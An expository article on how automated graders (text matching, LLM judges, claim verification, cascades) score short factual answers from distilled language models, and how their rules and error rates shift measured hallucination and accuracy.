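| A | June 24, 1869 (false) | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Rejects | 0.83 |
| B | 125 (false) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Accepts | 0.67 |
| C | 2,111,532 (false) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Rejects | 0.71 |
| D | Sri Prakash (disputed) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Rejects | 0.91 |
| E | UMass Amherst (correct) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Rejects | 0.37 |

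Of the five answers, the only clearly correct one has the lowest edit similarity, and the one that passes the containment check is false. Overlap measures how much of the text is the same, but some parts of an answer matter more than others. In a date or a count, one wrong character can make the answer false. A student model that wrote 1895 for Racim's birth year would have 11 of the 12 characters in its answer right.

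Edit similarity makes more sense in the setting it came from, questions about text in photographs, such as the words on a shop sign. *Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (2019) introduced a version called ANLS for these questions. A wrong letter usually means that the model found the right sign but misread it slightly, so partial credit is reasonable. If the distance is more than half the length of the string, ANLS gives 0, on the assumption that the model picked the wrong text. A student answering from memory isn't reading text, so this reason for partial credit doesn't apply, and 1869 is as wrong as 1850 for Racim's birth year.

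An average similarity score doesn't show how many answers are exactly right. A student model whose ten answers each score 0.9 has the same average as a student with nine exact answers and a tenth that scores 0, but the first student may have got every fact wrong. *Keep Images in Sight* (2026), which uses ANLS on images of documents, cautions for this reason that a higher score need not mean more exact answers.

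### Numbers

Normalization can cause scoring errors on numbers. The SQuAD script deletes punctuation without leaving a space, so a student that omits the commas in "2,111,578" still matches. But the script also turns 3.5 into 35, so a student that answers 35 when the reference is 3.5 gets an exact match. It deletes minus signs too, so -5 matches 5.

The scoring script for VQA, a benchmark of questions about images, keeps decimal points, removes commas between digits and converts number words to digits, according to VQA's *Results Format Overview*. The SQuAD script does not convert number words. *Quasar* (2017), which used similar rules for trivia questions, notes that its human testers lost points for entering "0" when the key had "zero".

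Some evaluators treat numbers separately. *DROP* (2019), a reading test with many numerical answers, sets F1 to 0 when the numbers don't match, regardless of the other words. "23 episodes" scores 0 against "24 episodes" instead of 0.50. *EMemBench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, requires integers to be equal and dates to match exactly, and uses edit similarity only for other text. However, it recognizes dates only when they are written in digits as year-month-day, so a reference written as "June 24, 1896" would count as ordinary text, and the false date in A would score about 0.85.

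Finding the number in a response can also be hard. One rule in the NVIDIA toolkit takes the last number, so if a student correctly wrote that Radović "played 25 games in 2017–18", the rule would pick out 18. Allowing a margin of error can also let wrong answers pass. The 5% margin that *Keep Images in Sight* allows for numbers read from charts would accept 1869 when the correct answer is 1896.

Faults like these have changed the scores of thousands of models. In 2023, Hugging Face added DROP to its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on the leaderboard's other benchmarks. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* investigation traced the low scores to two faults.

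One scoring error came from the normalization code, which split each text at spaces, hyphens and vertical bars, then converted numbers to a standard form, so that "10" in the reference became "10.0". Models often wrote the answer, a line break and then "Passage:", continuing the pattern of the examples in their prompt. Because the code didn't split at line breaks, it treated "10" and "Passage" as a single item and didn't convert the number. A later step separated them, but the model's "10" was never converted, so a correct answer failed to match the reference.

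The other fault was that the software stopped a model's output at the first full stop. An answer of 12.25 was cut to 12, and no model got a decimal answer right. Capable models that followed the format of the examples also continued after a correct answer, writing a plausible next passage until they reached a full stop, and the extra words lowered their F1.

When the investigators cut each output at its first line break and scored it again, the DROP results agreed well with the models' other scores. Rescoring couldn't restore the missing decimals, however, and a proper correction required rerunning more than half of the examples. Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard instead. The scoring code had closely followed the benchmark's official version, so using the official script would not have prevented the problem.

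The same leaderboard had a similar problem scoring difficult math questions. Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 models ever submitted with a better parser, as described in *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), and the models gained an average of 61 correct answers out of 1,324. The old parser had rejected 0.333333 when the key had 1/3, and it often failed to find the answer in a model's output. Scores for DeepSeek's models almost tripled, because those models usually put their answers in a box with a typesetting command the old parser couldn't read. A student distilled from one of them would probably learn to use the box too, and its score under the old parser could have fallen even as its math improved.

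### Names

A correct name can fail to match the reference because one person or place can have many correct names with few letters in common. *What's in a Name?* (Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber, 2021) gives the example of a model that answered "Tim Cook" when asked who heads Apple. The reference listed only "Timothy Donald Cook", so exact match marked "Tim Cook" wrong, just as it would "Tim Apple".

"What's in a Name? Answer Equivalence for Open-Domain Question Answering" added every alias listed for each reference answer in Freebase, a large database of facts. For TriviaQA, it used the Wikipedia aliases that came with the dataset. The average number of accepted answers on Natural Questions rose from 1.74 to 13.04. The same model answers then scored higher on exact match, rising from 34.9 to 36.4 on Natural Questions, from 18.9 to 19.6 on SQuAD and from 49.9 to 54.7 on TriviaQA. In TriviaQA, 93%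 of the answers are named entities such as people and places.

Adding accepted answers can only raise a score, so the researchers checked whether the newly accepted answers were correct. From each of the three datasets, they read 50 answers that had changed from wrong to right, and they judged 145 of the 150 correct. While checking training examples, they also found aliases that didn't answer the question. The database gave "France" as an alias of Paris, but the question asked for a city in France. Another question asked for the nickname of Everton football club, and the aliases for "the people's club" included "Everton F. C.", the name already in the question.

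An alias list would very likely solve example E, since "UMass Amherst" is commonly used. It wouldn't solve D unless it included "Sri Prakash", and it can't include every misspelling of a name. Initials can prevent a match even when the spelling is right. The SQuAD script turns "J.K. Rowling" into "jk rowling" and "J. K. Rowling" into "j k rowling", which don't match. It also keeps accents, so "Radovic" doesn't match "Radović".

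Transliterated names vary even more. Like the SimpleQA Verified instructions, the instructions in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) allow misspellings of "Hyung Won Chung". Exact match would reject all three variants they list, such as "Hyong Won Choong".

An edit-similarity threshold that accepts misspelled names can also accept the names of different people. "Hyong Won Choong" has a similarity of 0.81 to the reference, while "George W. Bush" has a similarity of 0.87 to "George H. W. Bush", his father. A threshold low enough to accept the misspelling would therefore also accept one president's name for the other's. If the evaluator applied it to every answer, it would accept the false date in A as well. A grader needs to know which people exist to distinguish a misspelled name from the name of someone else.

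Larger collections of names help only to a limited extent. Huang treated the text of links to a Wikipedia article as names for the article's subject, and collected more than 11 million matching and non-matching pairs of names. Annotators who checked 50 pairs found 98% of the labels correct. But the non-matching pairs combined names from articles chosen at random, so they probably seldom included names as hard to tell apart as those of the two Bushes. Huang suggests building harder pairs from similar-looking names in future versions.

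### When a student keeps 90% of its teacher's score

Distillation papers often report a student's matching score as a percentage of its teacher's. In *Exploring the Limits of Model Compression in LLMs*, Datta, Doll and colleagues (2025) found that students kept more than 90% of their teachers' performance on SQuAD 2.0 and MLQA, a multilingual reading test. The scores were exact match and ROUGE-L, averaged over five runs. The teachers were Qwen2.5-7B and Pythia-2.8B, each fine-tuned on the relevant test's training data, and the students ranged from 3 billion parameters down to 70 million.

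The 90% figure applies to the larger students, and the best of them exceeded it. On SQuAD without a worked example in the prompt, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student got 64.09% exact matches and its teacher got 62.51%. The smallest Pythia student did much worse, scoring 13.97 on the English part of MLQA against its teacher's 38.14. Distilled students generally beat copies of the same models that the researchers had fine-tuned without a teacher.

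The result's implications for invented details are much less clear, because both tests supply a passage in which a student model can find the answer and copy it. For example, Datta and colleagues print a question about the year a Bruce Willis collection came out, and the passage begins with "2001" followed by the title. A student that finds and copies answers well may still get the year wrong when it has to answer from memory.

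The percentage also doesn't show whether teacher and student get the same questions right. If a teacher answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and its student answers 54, the student's score is 90% of the teacher's, but the number of questions both get right could be anywhere from 14 to 54.

The scores also don't show what the wrong answers were. With one worked example in the prompt, the best Qwen student scored 48.45 on exact match and 73.47 on ROUGE-L on English MLQA. If its exact matches got full marks on ROUGE-L, the remaining answers averaged about 49 out of 100. We can't tell from these averages whether the half-matching answers were harmless, like a phrase with an extra word, or were like "23 episodes".

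A result for the Pythia teacher suggests that wording accounts for some of the misses. On SQuAD, adding a worked example lowered its exact-match score from 59.78 to 43.23, but its ROUGE-L score only from 70.46 to 66.36. Datta and colleagues suggest several causes, including the longer prompt and overfitting. The pattern is also consistent with the model often finding the right phrase but copying slightly too much or too little of it.

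SQuAD 2.0 can be used to look for invented answers because it includes questions that the passage doesn't answer. If a student model answers one of these anyway, it is making something up, at least relative to the passage. Datta and colleagues chose the dataset partly for these questions but report a single score for answerable and unanswerable questions combined, so readers can't tell whether the students invented answers more often than their teachers did.

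### Where matching works

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, describes automatic checks of this kind as reproducible, inexpensive and easy to audit. Anyone with the answers and the script can reproduce the score and see why each answer passed or failed. Because the checks are inexpensive, an evaluator can score every saved version of a student during training. Any change in score between versions comes from the answers, since the grader stays the same. Raschka advises settling the normalization rules before looking at the model's mistakes, for the same reason that human graders need their rules in advance.

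Exact match is also reliable when it accepts an answer. A wrong answer can pass only if the key is wrong or normalization merges two different answers, such as 3.5 and 35. Because the whole answer must match, exact match rejects a correct name with a false detail added. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) report in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* that exact match accepted none of the 26 wrong answers in their pilot study, though it rejected many correct ones.

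This makes exact match a good first step. After checking that the script handles decimals and minus signs, the evaluator can accept the answers that match and pass only the rest to a slower grader. Feng and colleagues designed their grader in a similar way: it accepts an answer that matches the reference and looks for outside evidence when the answer doesn't match. In the running examples, all five answers would go to the slower grader, which would have to accept "UMass Amherst" without also accepting 1869.

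## Grading by a language model

Evaluators often use a large language model to grade answers when text matching can't determine whether they are correct. The grading model can handle short forms, odd spellings and full sentences much as a person would, but its grades depend on the rules in its prompt. Two sensible sets of rules can give the same student model different scores.

### What the grader receives and returns

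The evaluator fills in a template with the question, the reference answer (many prompts call it the "gold target") and the student's response. The template also contains the grading rules and usually some worked examples. The grading model replies with a grade, often a single letter, and a script counts the grades. Because the reference is in the prompt, the grader only has to judge whether two short texts give the same answer, which is much easier than recalling, for example, when Mohammed Racim was born.

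*Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 mini to grade factual answers, on the grounds that hand-written normalization rules can't cover every harmless variation in wording. The grader accepts aliases, rejects a long answer that misses the key information, and returns a brief explanation with a score of 0 or 1. Because there are only two scores, a student model that answers "I don't know" gets the same 0 as one that invents a number, as it would under exact match.

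Scores also depend on how the surrounding software handles the grader's output. A grader sometimes returns something other than a valid grade, and *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) counts those cases as "not attempted". This is risky because it records the grader's failure as if the student had declined to answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) has a separate grade, "unknown", for cases where the grader can't tell whether the response agrees with the reference. It also samples three grades for each response and averages them, since a grader may not give the same grade every time.

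Another default, having the model under test grade its own answers, is worse for small models. It applies when the evaluator doesn't name a grader, according to Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, the documentation for a public implementation of both benchmarks. A student with a billion parameters may not be able to follow a thousand words of grading rules. The versions before and after distillation would also be graded by different models, so a change in the score could come from the answers or from the grading.

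### The SimpleQA prompt of 2024

Several later prompts are based on the one that Wei and colleagues wrote for SimpleQA. That prompt begins with sample responses for each of the three grades, all to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. It then gives notes on special cases, followed by the new question, reference answer and response, and ends with a request for a single-letter grade.

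Most of the notes make the grader more lenient in ways that text matching can't be. If the reference contains more than the question asks for, the response needs only the part that answers the question. The response can also leave out anything the question implies, so "San Francisco" is enough when the reference adds "California". The grader also accepts a misspelled name if it is clearly the same name.

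For numbers, the response had to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. In the prompt's example, the reference is a citation count of "120k", which has two significant figures. Anything that rounds to 120k is correct, including 115k and 124k, while 113k is incorrect. "Around 100k" is graded as not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference.

This rule makes the margin depend on how someone wrote the reference number. A reference of 120k allows an error of about 4% in either direction, but 120,314 allows none. The prompt also contradicts the rule in an example meant to show that a response can omit the unit. The example accepts "1.75" for a height of 1.73 m, although the last figure is wrong.

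### Accepted ranges for numbers

To find weaknesses in this prompt, Haas and colleagues had the grader mark each response ten times at a high temperature, which makes its output more random. They then read the responses whose grades varied most. Approximate numbers were a recurring problem. For example, a model answered that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 180 stars an hour, while the reference answer was 200.

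Their revised prompt drops the rule about significant figures. Instead, each numerical reference answer that allows some error includes an accepted range, and the grader accepts any answer inside it. The width of the range depends on the kind of quantity. For a count of 8,282 United Nations volunteers, for instance, the range is 8,199 to 8,365.

| Kind of answer | Accepted margin | Number of questions |
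|---|---|---|
| Counts of separate items up to 50, and values that are exact by nature | None | 89 (44%) |
| Medium quantities, generally 51 to 10,000, such as lengths and votes | About 1% | 84 (42%) |
| Very large quantities, generally over 10,000, such as national budgets | About 5% | 12 (6%) |
| Identifiers, codes and faulty data | Excluded from the scheme | 16 (8%) |

The range sizes are only guidelines, and individual ranges vary. The 1989 Cape Town Cycle Tour was 105 km long, and its range of 103 to 107 km is closer to 2%. The range for the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, is much narrower than 1%, which is sensible because a 1% error would put the city about 36 km away. For an Indian chief justice's tenure of 1 year and 161 days, the range allows one day either way. The old prompt marked one model incorrect for answering 162 days instead of 161, a difference that comes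 from counting both the first and last days.

Dates are a separate type of answer, and the reference for Racim's birth has no range. A 1% margin would have allowed any year from 1878 to 1914.

Adding the ranges raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large model, from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. The score combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones. In a distillation paper, a gain of that size could easily be mistaken for an improvement in the student model, so scores from the two prompts shouldn't be compared directly.

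### Hedges and lists of guesses

The two prompts also treat uncertain answers differently. Under the 2024 prompt, a hedged response was correct only if it included the whole reference answer and nothing incorrect. For example, a list of possible pairs of names for Obama's daughters was graded incorrect even though it included the right pair. Under the 2025 prompt, a response can mention several candidates if it eventually commits to one, and the grader judges that one. A response that never commits is graded "not attempted".

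Suppose a student answers that Racim was born on June 24 of either 1869 or 1896 and doesn't choose. This answer is incorrect under the 2024 rules and not attempted under the 2025 rules. If the student mentions both years but settles on 1896, the correct year, the answer is correct under the 2025 rules but would probably still be incorrect under the 2024 rules because it includes a wrong date. Settling on 1869 is incorrect under both.

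Haas and colleagues wanted to prevent models from gaining by listing guesses. A list that doesn't commit to one answer earns no credit under either prompt, but the older prompt grades it as wrong and the 2025 prompt grades it as "not attempted". This affects the hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. For example, if a student model gets 20 of 100 questions right, gets 60 wrong and leaves 20 unattempted, its hallucination rate is 60/80, or 75%. If 15 of the wrong answers are uncommitted lists, the 2025 prompt moves them to "not attempted", and the rate for the same answers falls to 45/80, or about 56%.

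### The running examples under both prompts

Haas and colleagues report both grades for example C. The other grades in this table follow from the rules.

| | Student's answer | 2024 prompt | 2025 prompt | Deciding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | June 24, 1869 | Incorrect | Incorrect | The date contradicts the reference |
| B | 125 | Incorrect | Incorrect | The correct count, 25, allows no margin |
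| C | 2,111,532 | Incorrect | Correct | The range allows an error of about 5% |
| D | Sri Prakash | Probably correct | Probably correct | Misspellings of the same name pass |
| E | UMass Amherst | Correct | Correct | Only the meaning matters |

Both prompts do better than text matching here, since they accept the university's short name and reject the false date.

The measured effect of distillation depends on the grader. The student's score falls from two out of five to one with a strict human reader, stays at two with the 2024 prompt, and rises to three with the 2025 prompt.

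### Wrong digits inside the range

The accepted range for visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 runs from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. It contains 211,158 whole numbers, only one of which is the official figure. Every number from 2,100,000 to 2,199,999 is in this range, so a student model that gets the first two digits right and invents the other five will always be marked correct.

There is a good argument for accepting a close figure, because someone who knows that the castle had about 2.1 million visitors knows the useful part of the fact, and sources often disagree about large totals. But the model presented all seven digits as the official figure, so a reader who copied it into a report would be repeating an invented number.

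Accepting any number within a range is a particular problem for studies of distillation, because a student model that has only partly learned a number might well keep the leading digits and lose the rest, and the grade wouldn't show the loss. The reference gives the exact value beside the range, so a short script can compare the digits and report how many of the "correct" numerical answers are exact. In this benchmark, the check applies to the 96 questions that allow a margin of about 1% or 5%. Someone would still have to look up the near misses, since a few may come from another reputable source.

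### Details that the reference doesn't cover

Under the 2025 prompt, the grader should ignore extra details unless they contradict the reference. For the question about the governor of Assam, the reference is only a name, so the grader would ignore the date in the response, 27 May 1950, even if it were wrong. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) similarly has the grader disregard extra claims that don't help establish the requested answer.

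*Cortex* (2026) takes the opposite approach and counts a response as incorrect if it "adds a false claim". This rule may be less strict in practice than it sounds, because the grader sees only the question, the reference and the answer that a script has extracted from the response. The script may have removed any extra detail, and the grader has to rely on memory to judge any that remains. That memory is unreliable for the facts surrounding SimpleQA's questions, since at least one strong model got each question wrong.

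A more dependable method is to check every claim in the response against outside evidence. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A language model splits each sentence into small claims that can be true or false, and rewrites them so that each makes sense alone. A search then collects evidence for each claim, and a verifier labels the claim as supported or not. The Assam response would give roughly these claims:

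1. Sri Prakasa was governor of Assam from 16 February to 27 May 1949.
2. Sri Prakasa took office as governor of Assam on 16 February 1949.
3. Sri Prakasa served as governor of Assam until 27 May 1950.

The last claim now gets its own search and its own label, so a wrong year no longer hides behind a correct name.

Checking claims separately takes more work than ordinary grading, which needs one call to a model. These three claims need seven steps for a single short answer: one call to split the response, three searches and three verdicts. Longer responses need far more. When two researchers checked the splitting step by hand for *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), 15 responses produced 410 claims, about 27 each. The splitting was accurate, with one claim misrepresenting its source and three claims missing. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution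 for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) checks whole sentences instead, because splitting them into single facts took so much more computing.

Methods differ in which claims they look up. SAFE searches the web for every fact, while VeriScore first discards statements that nobody could verify, such as opinions (*ElementCheck*, 2026). *EAVer* (2026) groups claims about the same person or thing and searches only if the verifier has low confidence in at least one of them. This saves many searches, but if the verifier has high confidence in a whole group, the method runs no search that could correct its mistakes.

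*DecMetrics* (2025) notes that two models may split the same text into different numbers of claims and so produce different scores. If the date in the Assam response is false, two of the three claims are supported, or 67%. A model that also counted the response's closing remark, that the period in the question falls within Prakasa's tenure, as a fourth claim could produce a score of 75%. A claim labeled "unsupported" may still be true. *EAVer* uses that label when the evidence fails to confirm a claim, which may happen often with obscure facts.

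For closed questions, it seems best to grade the direct answer as usual and report separately how many responses contain a false extra claim. That second figure should come with the average response length, because a student that has learned from its teacher to elaborate has more chances to make an error, such as a wrong date, than one that answers only "Sri Prakasa".

If the evaluator knows in advance which details to check, a grading model can compare each one with its own reference answer, which takes less work than searching for evidence. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) used this method on models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, asking for five facts in one long answer. Accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth, although the later facts may also have been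 harder. The method misses details that nobody asked for, but the result is a reason to be suspicious of what a small model writes after its main answer.

### False refusals and broken text

Under the original definition, a nonsensical answer counts as "not attempted" because it neither gives the reference answer nor contradicts it. This loophole affects weak models most.

In *KoSimpleQA*, Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) tested models on 938 questions about Korean culture. Their grader was marking three kinds of response as "not attempted" that they thought should be "incorrect". In the first kind, the model claimed that there were no clear records of the first person from outside Italy to win a certain music award, when the winner was the soprano Sumi Jo. In the second, the model was asked for a painter's courtesy name and talked about a different painter. In the third, the model answered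 a question about a piano competition with garbled text in a mixture of languages.

The revised prompt from Ko and colleagues reserves "not attempted" for responses that clearly say the model doesn't know or can't answer, and that offer no guess or explanation. A response counts as incorrect if it invents a reason for not knowing, is irrelevant or is incoherent. They tested the change on the output of a 14-billion-parameter model, and the grader's agreement with human experts on whether a response was incorrect or not attempted rose from 75.27% to 97.58%.

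The rule about missing records makes sense because "no record exists" is a claim about the world, which is false if the answer is in the key, whereas "I can't find this" describes the model's own limits. Haas and colleagues are more lenient. They added examples to their prompt so that the grader would consistently mark responses claiming the information is unavailable as "not attempted".

The difference could be large for very small students. Suppose a student gets 5 of 100 questions right and 65 wrong, and the grader marks the other 30 as not attempted. Its hallucination rate is the share of the 95 questions it didn't get right that were marked wrong, which is 65/95, or 68%. If 20 of the 30 unattempted responses are false refusals or gibberish, the revised rule counts them as wrong, and the rate rises to 85/95, or 89%. Under the old rule, a student that wrote incoherent text could appear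 more cautious than one that answered in clear sentences.

The revised rule counts both invented facts and broken text as "incorrect", although they have different remedies and only invented facts are hallucinations in the usual sense. It would be better to count broken text separately when evaluating tiny student models. The prompt is also somewhat inconsistent, because it keeps an older example in which an uncommitted list of guesses is graded "not attempted", while one of its new rules makes speculation "incorrect". The high agreement suggests that the grader could handle the 14-billion-parameter model's responses, but those of a model a tenth of the size may be quite different.

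### Partly correct answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses a fourth grade, "partially correct", for an answer that is accurate and nearly complete but has the wrong level of detail. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partially correct, while 28.0 is incorrect.

Under the 2024 SimpleQA prompt, the same answer of 25 would be incorrect because it isn't correct to the last significant figure. It would be correct with an accepted range of 1%, since that range would extend to just over 25.

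The extra grade is useful for comparing a student before and after distillation. If its answer changes from 24.8 to 25, it has lost some precision but not the fact, and a separate grade makes that visible. In the formula that Jackson and colleagues use for the hallucination rate, partly correct answers count among the questions the model did not get right but not among the wrong answers:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

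Moving an answer from "incorrect" to "partially correct" therefore lowers the hallucination rate and leaves accuracy unchanged.

The boundary of the new grade is hard to state, and the prompt's examples conflict. An answer of 28.1 million is partially correct when the reference is 28 million, because it gives more detail than required, but 100.2 million is fully correct when the reference is 100 million. The prompt also keeps the 2024 rule about significant figures and its example accepting 1.75 for 1.73. Version numbers and other identifiers are exempt and must match exactly, so "1.5" is incorrect when the reference is "1.5.0". Example C would be incorrect under the rule for ordinary numbers.

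Jackson and colleagues chose their grading model by comparing several candidates' grades with human grades. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human grades better than GPT-5 and two large open models did, though the paper doesn't give the agreement rates. This is a better way to choose a grader than taking the strongest model available. For small student models, it is better to make the comparison on their own responses, which are likely to contain more garbled names and broken sentences than a large model's.

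### Matching first, then judging the misses

A cascade checks for an exact match first and sends only the answers that don't match to a grading model. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one to grade models of 4 and 9 billion parameters that answer questions with a search tool. A script extracts the final answer and compares it with the list of accepted answers. If none matches, a language model receives the question, the accepted answers, the full response and the extracted answer, writes a short analysis and grades the answer as correct or incorrect.

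The model in the second step accepts abbreviations and aliases, so it should mark "UMass Amherst" correct. It also accepts "a different but correct level of specificity", so it might mark "1896" correct for a question about Racim's full date of birth. The only grades are correct and incorrect. An evaluator studying hallucination would need to add a "not attempted" grade to the second step, since refusals never match the key and therefore always reach that step.

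*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) grades long responses with a cascade of up to three steps. First, a small, fast model trained to recognize whether one text supports another checks whether the response states the required fact. If the model finds that it does, the fact counts as correct. Otherwise a larger language model grades the fact. If the larger model accepts a fact that the small model classified as contradicted by the response, a final arbiter decides. The arbiter is rarely needed, so the first two steps account for most of the computation.

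A cascade saves money and also prevents the grading model from rejecting correct answers that match the key, since those answers are never sent to it. Nearly all wrong answers still go to the grading model, which can mistakenly accept them. This can have an odd effect on the score. Suppose a student model answers 1,000 questions and gets 400 right, of which 300 match the key exactly, and the grading model wrongly rejects 3% of the correct answers it receives and wrongly accepts 3% of the incorrect ones.

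| | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Total mistakes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading model alone | 12 | 18 | 30 | 406 |
| Cascade | 3 | 18 | 21 | 415 |

The cascade makes fewer mistakes, but its score is further from the true 400 because fewer strict errors are left to offset the lenient ones. The balance between strict and lenient errors can also shift between two versions of a student. If distillation teaches the student to answer in full sentences and the script doesn't extract the bare answer first, fewer of its correct answers will match the key and more will depend on the grading model.

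## How often automated graders are wrong, and what that does to a student's score

Automated graders wrongly reject correct answers and wrongly accept incorrect ones at very different rates. If both rates were 3%, the errors would be easy to allow for. The difference matters most for a weak student model, because the grader has hundreds of incorrect answers it could accept and only a few correct ones it could reject. To measure both error rates, researchers have people grade some of the same answers.

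### What exact match missed

Feng and colleagues began with a pilot study in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B answered 300 questions, 100 each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The HotpotQA questions came with paragraphs to read. Two people graded both models' answers to 90 of the questions, 180 answers in all, and a third settled their disagreements. They judged 115 answers correct and 26 wrong, and nearly all of the other 39 were refusals.

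Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. The rejected answers included paraphrases, answers missing from the reference list, and answers that conflicted with a partly wrong reference. A containment test reduced the false rejections to 19 but accepted two wrong answers. Because the sample had only 26 wrong answers, exact match's true rate of accepting wrong answers could still be as high as about 11% (at 95% confidence).

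Grading errors that all go in the same direction can also make a model too cautious. Developers sometimes let a model answer only when its stated confidence is above a threshold, and they use graded answers to decide how to adjust that confidence. Feng and colleagues compared several adjustment rules by their Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the grade (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), where lower is better. The rules selected using exact match beat the models' unadjusted confidence by 0.239 when exact match supplied the grades, but were worse by 0.103 when humans graded the same answers. At a threshold of 80%, the selected rules held back 57 more correct answers per 100 than the unadjusted confidence did, and 8 more wrong ones.

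On a new set of 255 questions, the gap under human grades shrank to 0.017, a difference that could be due to chance. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but relying on exact match when training a student to say "I don't know" could produce one that says it even when it could answer correctly.

### Nine graders on the same answers

The main test in the paper used EVOUNA, a public collection of answers to Natural Questions and TriviaQA from five systems, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. Feng and colleagues drew 998 answers, each to a different question, and ran nine graders on them before anyone had labeled any. Two people then labeled 400 of the answers as correct or incorrect, looking up the facts themselves without seeing the reference answers. The 400 included all 167 answers on which the new grader, FactForm, disagreed with a language-model judge, plus 233 drawn at random from the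 rest. Feng and colleagues weighted the two groups to match their shares of the 998 answers. In the final labels, 272 answers were correct, 112 were incorrect, and 16 were refusals or impossible to settle.

Three of the graders match text. BEM is a model trained to recognize equivalent answers, and PEDANTS is a classifier built on the rules of quiz competitions. Three language-model judges receive only the question, the answer and the reference list. One gives a grade on five levels, another a score from 0 to 1, and the third a verdict of correct or incorrect.

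| Grader | Strict error | Lenient error | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.821 | 0.010 | 0.416 |
| Token F1 | 0.666 | 0.069 | 0.368 |
| Containment | 0.284 | 0.058 | 0.171 |
| BEM | 0.153 | 0.395 | 0.274 |
| PEDANTS | 0.164 | 0.318 | 0.241 |
| Five-level judge | 0.161 | 0.071 | 0.116 |
| Score judge | 0.169 | 0.062 | 0.116 |
| Binary judge | 0.198 | 0.027 | 0.112 |
| FactForm | 0.082 | 0.073 | 0.077 |

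The lenient error here is the average score a grader gave to wrong answers, and the strict error is the average amount by which its scores for correct answers fell short of 1. For a grader that gives only 0 or 1, these are the shares of wrong and correct answers it misgraded. BEM's lenient error of 0.395 could come partly from wrong answers that received half marks.

Exact match rejected 82% of correct answers here, about twice the share in the pilot. This is probably because the pilot's prompt demanded a concise answer, while EVOUNA contains full sentences such as "The largest city in Ohio is Columbus." The sampling also contributed. Half of the 998 answers were labeled incorrect in EVOUNA, so the sample has unusually many correct answers that the references don't cover. Graders that rely on references would probably make fewer strict errors on an ordinary mix of answers.

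The human labels are not fully reliable either. Cohen's kappa between the two labelers was 0.85 on the randomly drawn answers but only 0.50 on those where the automated graders had disagreed. Labeling took one of them about 11 hours and the other about 7, which is a modest amount of work for a study that reports a new student's factual accuracy.

### Looking up what the reference doesn't settle

When an answer doesn't match a reference, FactForm relies on a short note of outside evidence. A language model writes up to three Wikipedia searches from the question alone, so a false date in the answer can't bias the search toward pages that seem to support it. A second call condenses the results into the note.

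The judge then records on a form whether the response commits to one answer, how that answer relates to the references, and what the note implies about it. If the note implies nothing, the judge records whether its own knowledge supports the answer. It also marks any false statement about the thing the question asks for. A program turns the form into a score. An answer scores 1 if it matches a reference or the note supports it, 0 if the note contradicts it, and 0.75 if only the judge's own knowledge supports it. A false statement about the thing asked cuts the score to a quarter. The last step gives a 10% weight to the judge's overall estimate that the answer is right.

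The question about Ohio's largest city shows how a note can help. The references list Cleveland, which is no longer the largest, so the binary judge rejected "Columbus". The Wikipedia note supported "Columbus", and FactForm gave it full marks. But a poorly worded note can lead FactForm to reward a wrong answer. When asked which number on the Beaufort scale corresponds to a gale, one system answered 9. The reference is 8, but the note described a gale as spanning forces 8 and 9, and FactForm scored the wrong answer 0.98.

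FactForm's advantage came almost entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. The binary judge was more accurate on answers that EVOUNA labels correct, and FactForm cost about four times as much per answer. When Feng and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Terra instead of DeepSeek as the judge, FactForm's average error on the answers that all four language-model graders scored was 0.071, compared with about 0.05 for the simpler judges. That difference could be chance, but the result does not support the idea that the form helps every judge model.

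For small students, missing evidence is a bigger problem. The searches failed to settle 212 of the 998 questions, even though Natural Questions and TriviaQA mostly ask about well-known things. More obscure questions, such as how many games Matija Radović played for Hofstra, would probably leave more of the notes empty, and the judge would have to rely on its memory for facts that strong models often get wrong.

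Ungraded answers can also distort a score. In earlier versions of the grader, 79% to 89% of answers marked "cannot judge" were correct. Dropping those answers or counting them as wrong would therefore understate a model's accuracy.

### What a small check can establish

Many papers compare their grader's decisions with people's on a few dozen or a few hundred answers and report the agreement. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) used GPT-5-mini to grade 26,160 answers to questions about facts hidden in a long text by Balzac. One person graded 60 of those answers without seeing the model's grades and agreed with the model on 59.

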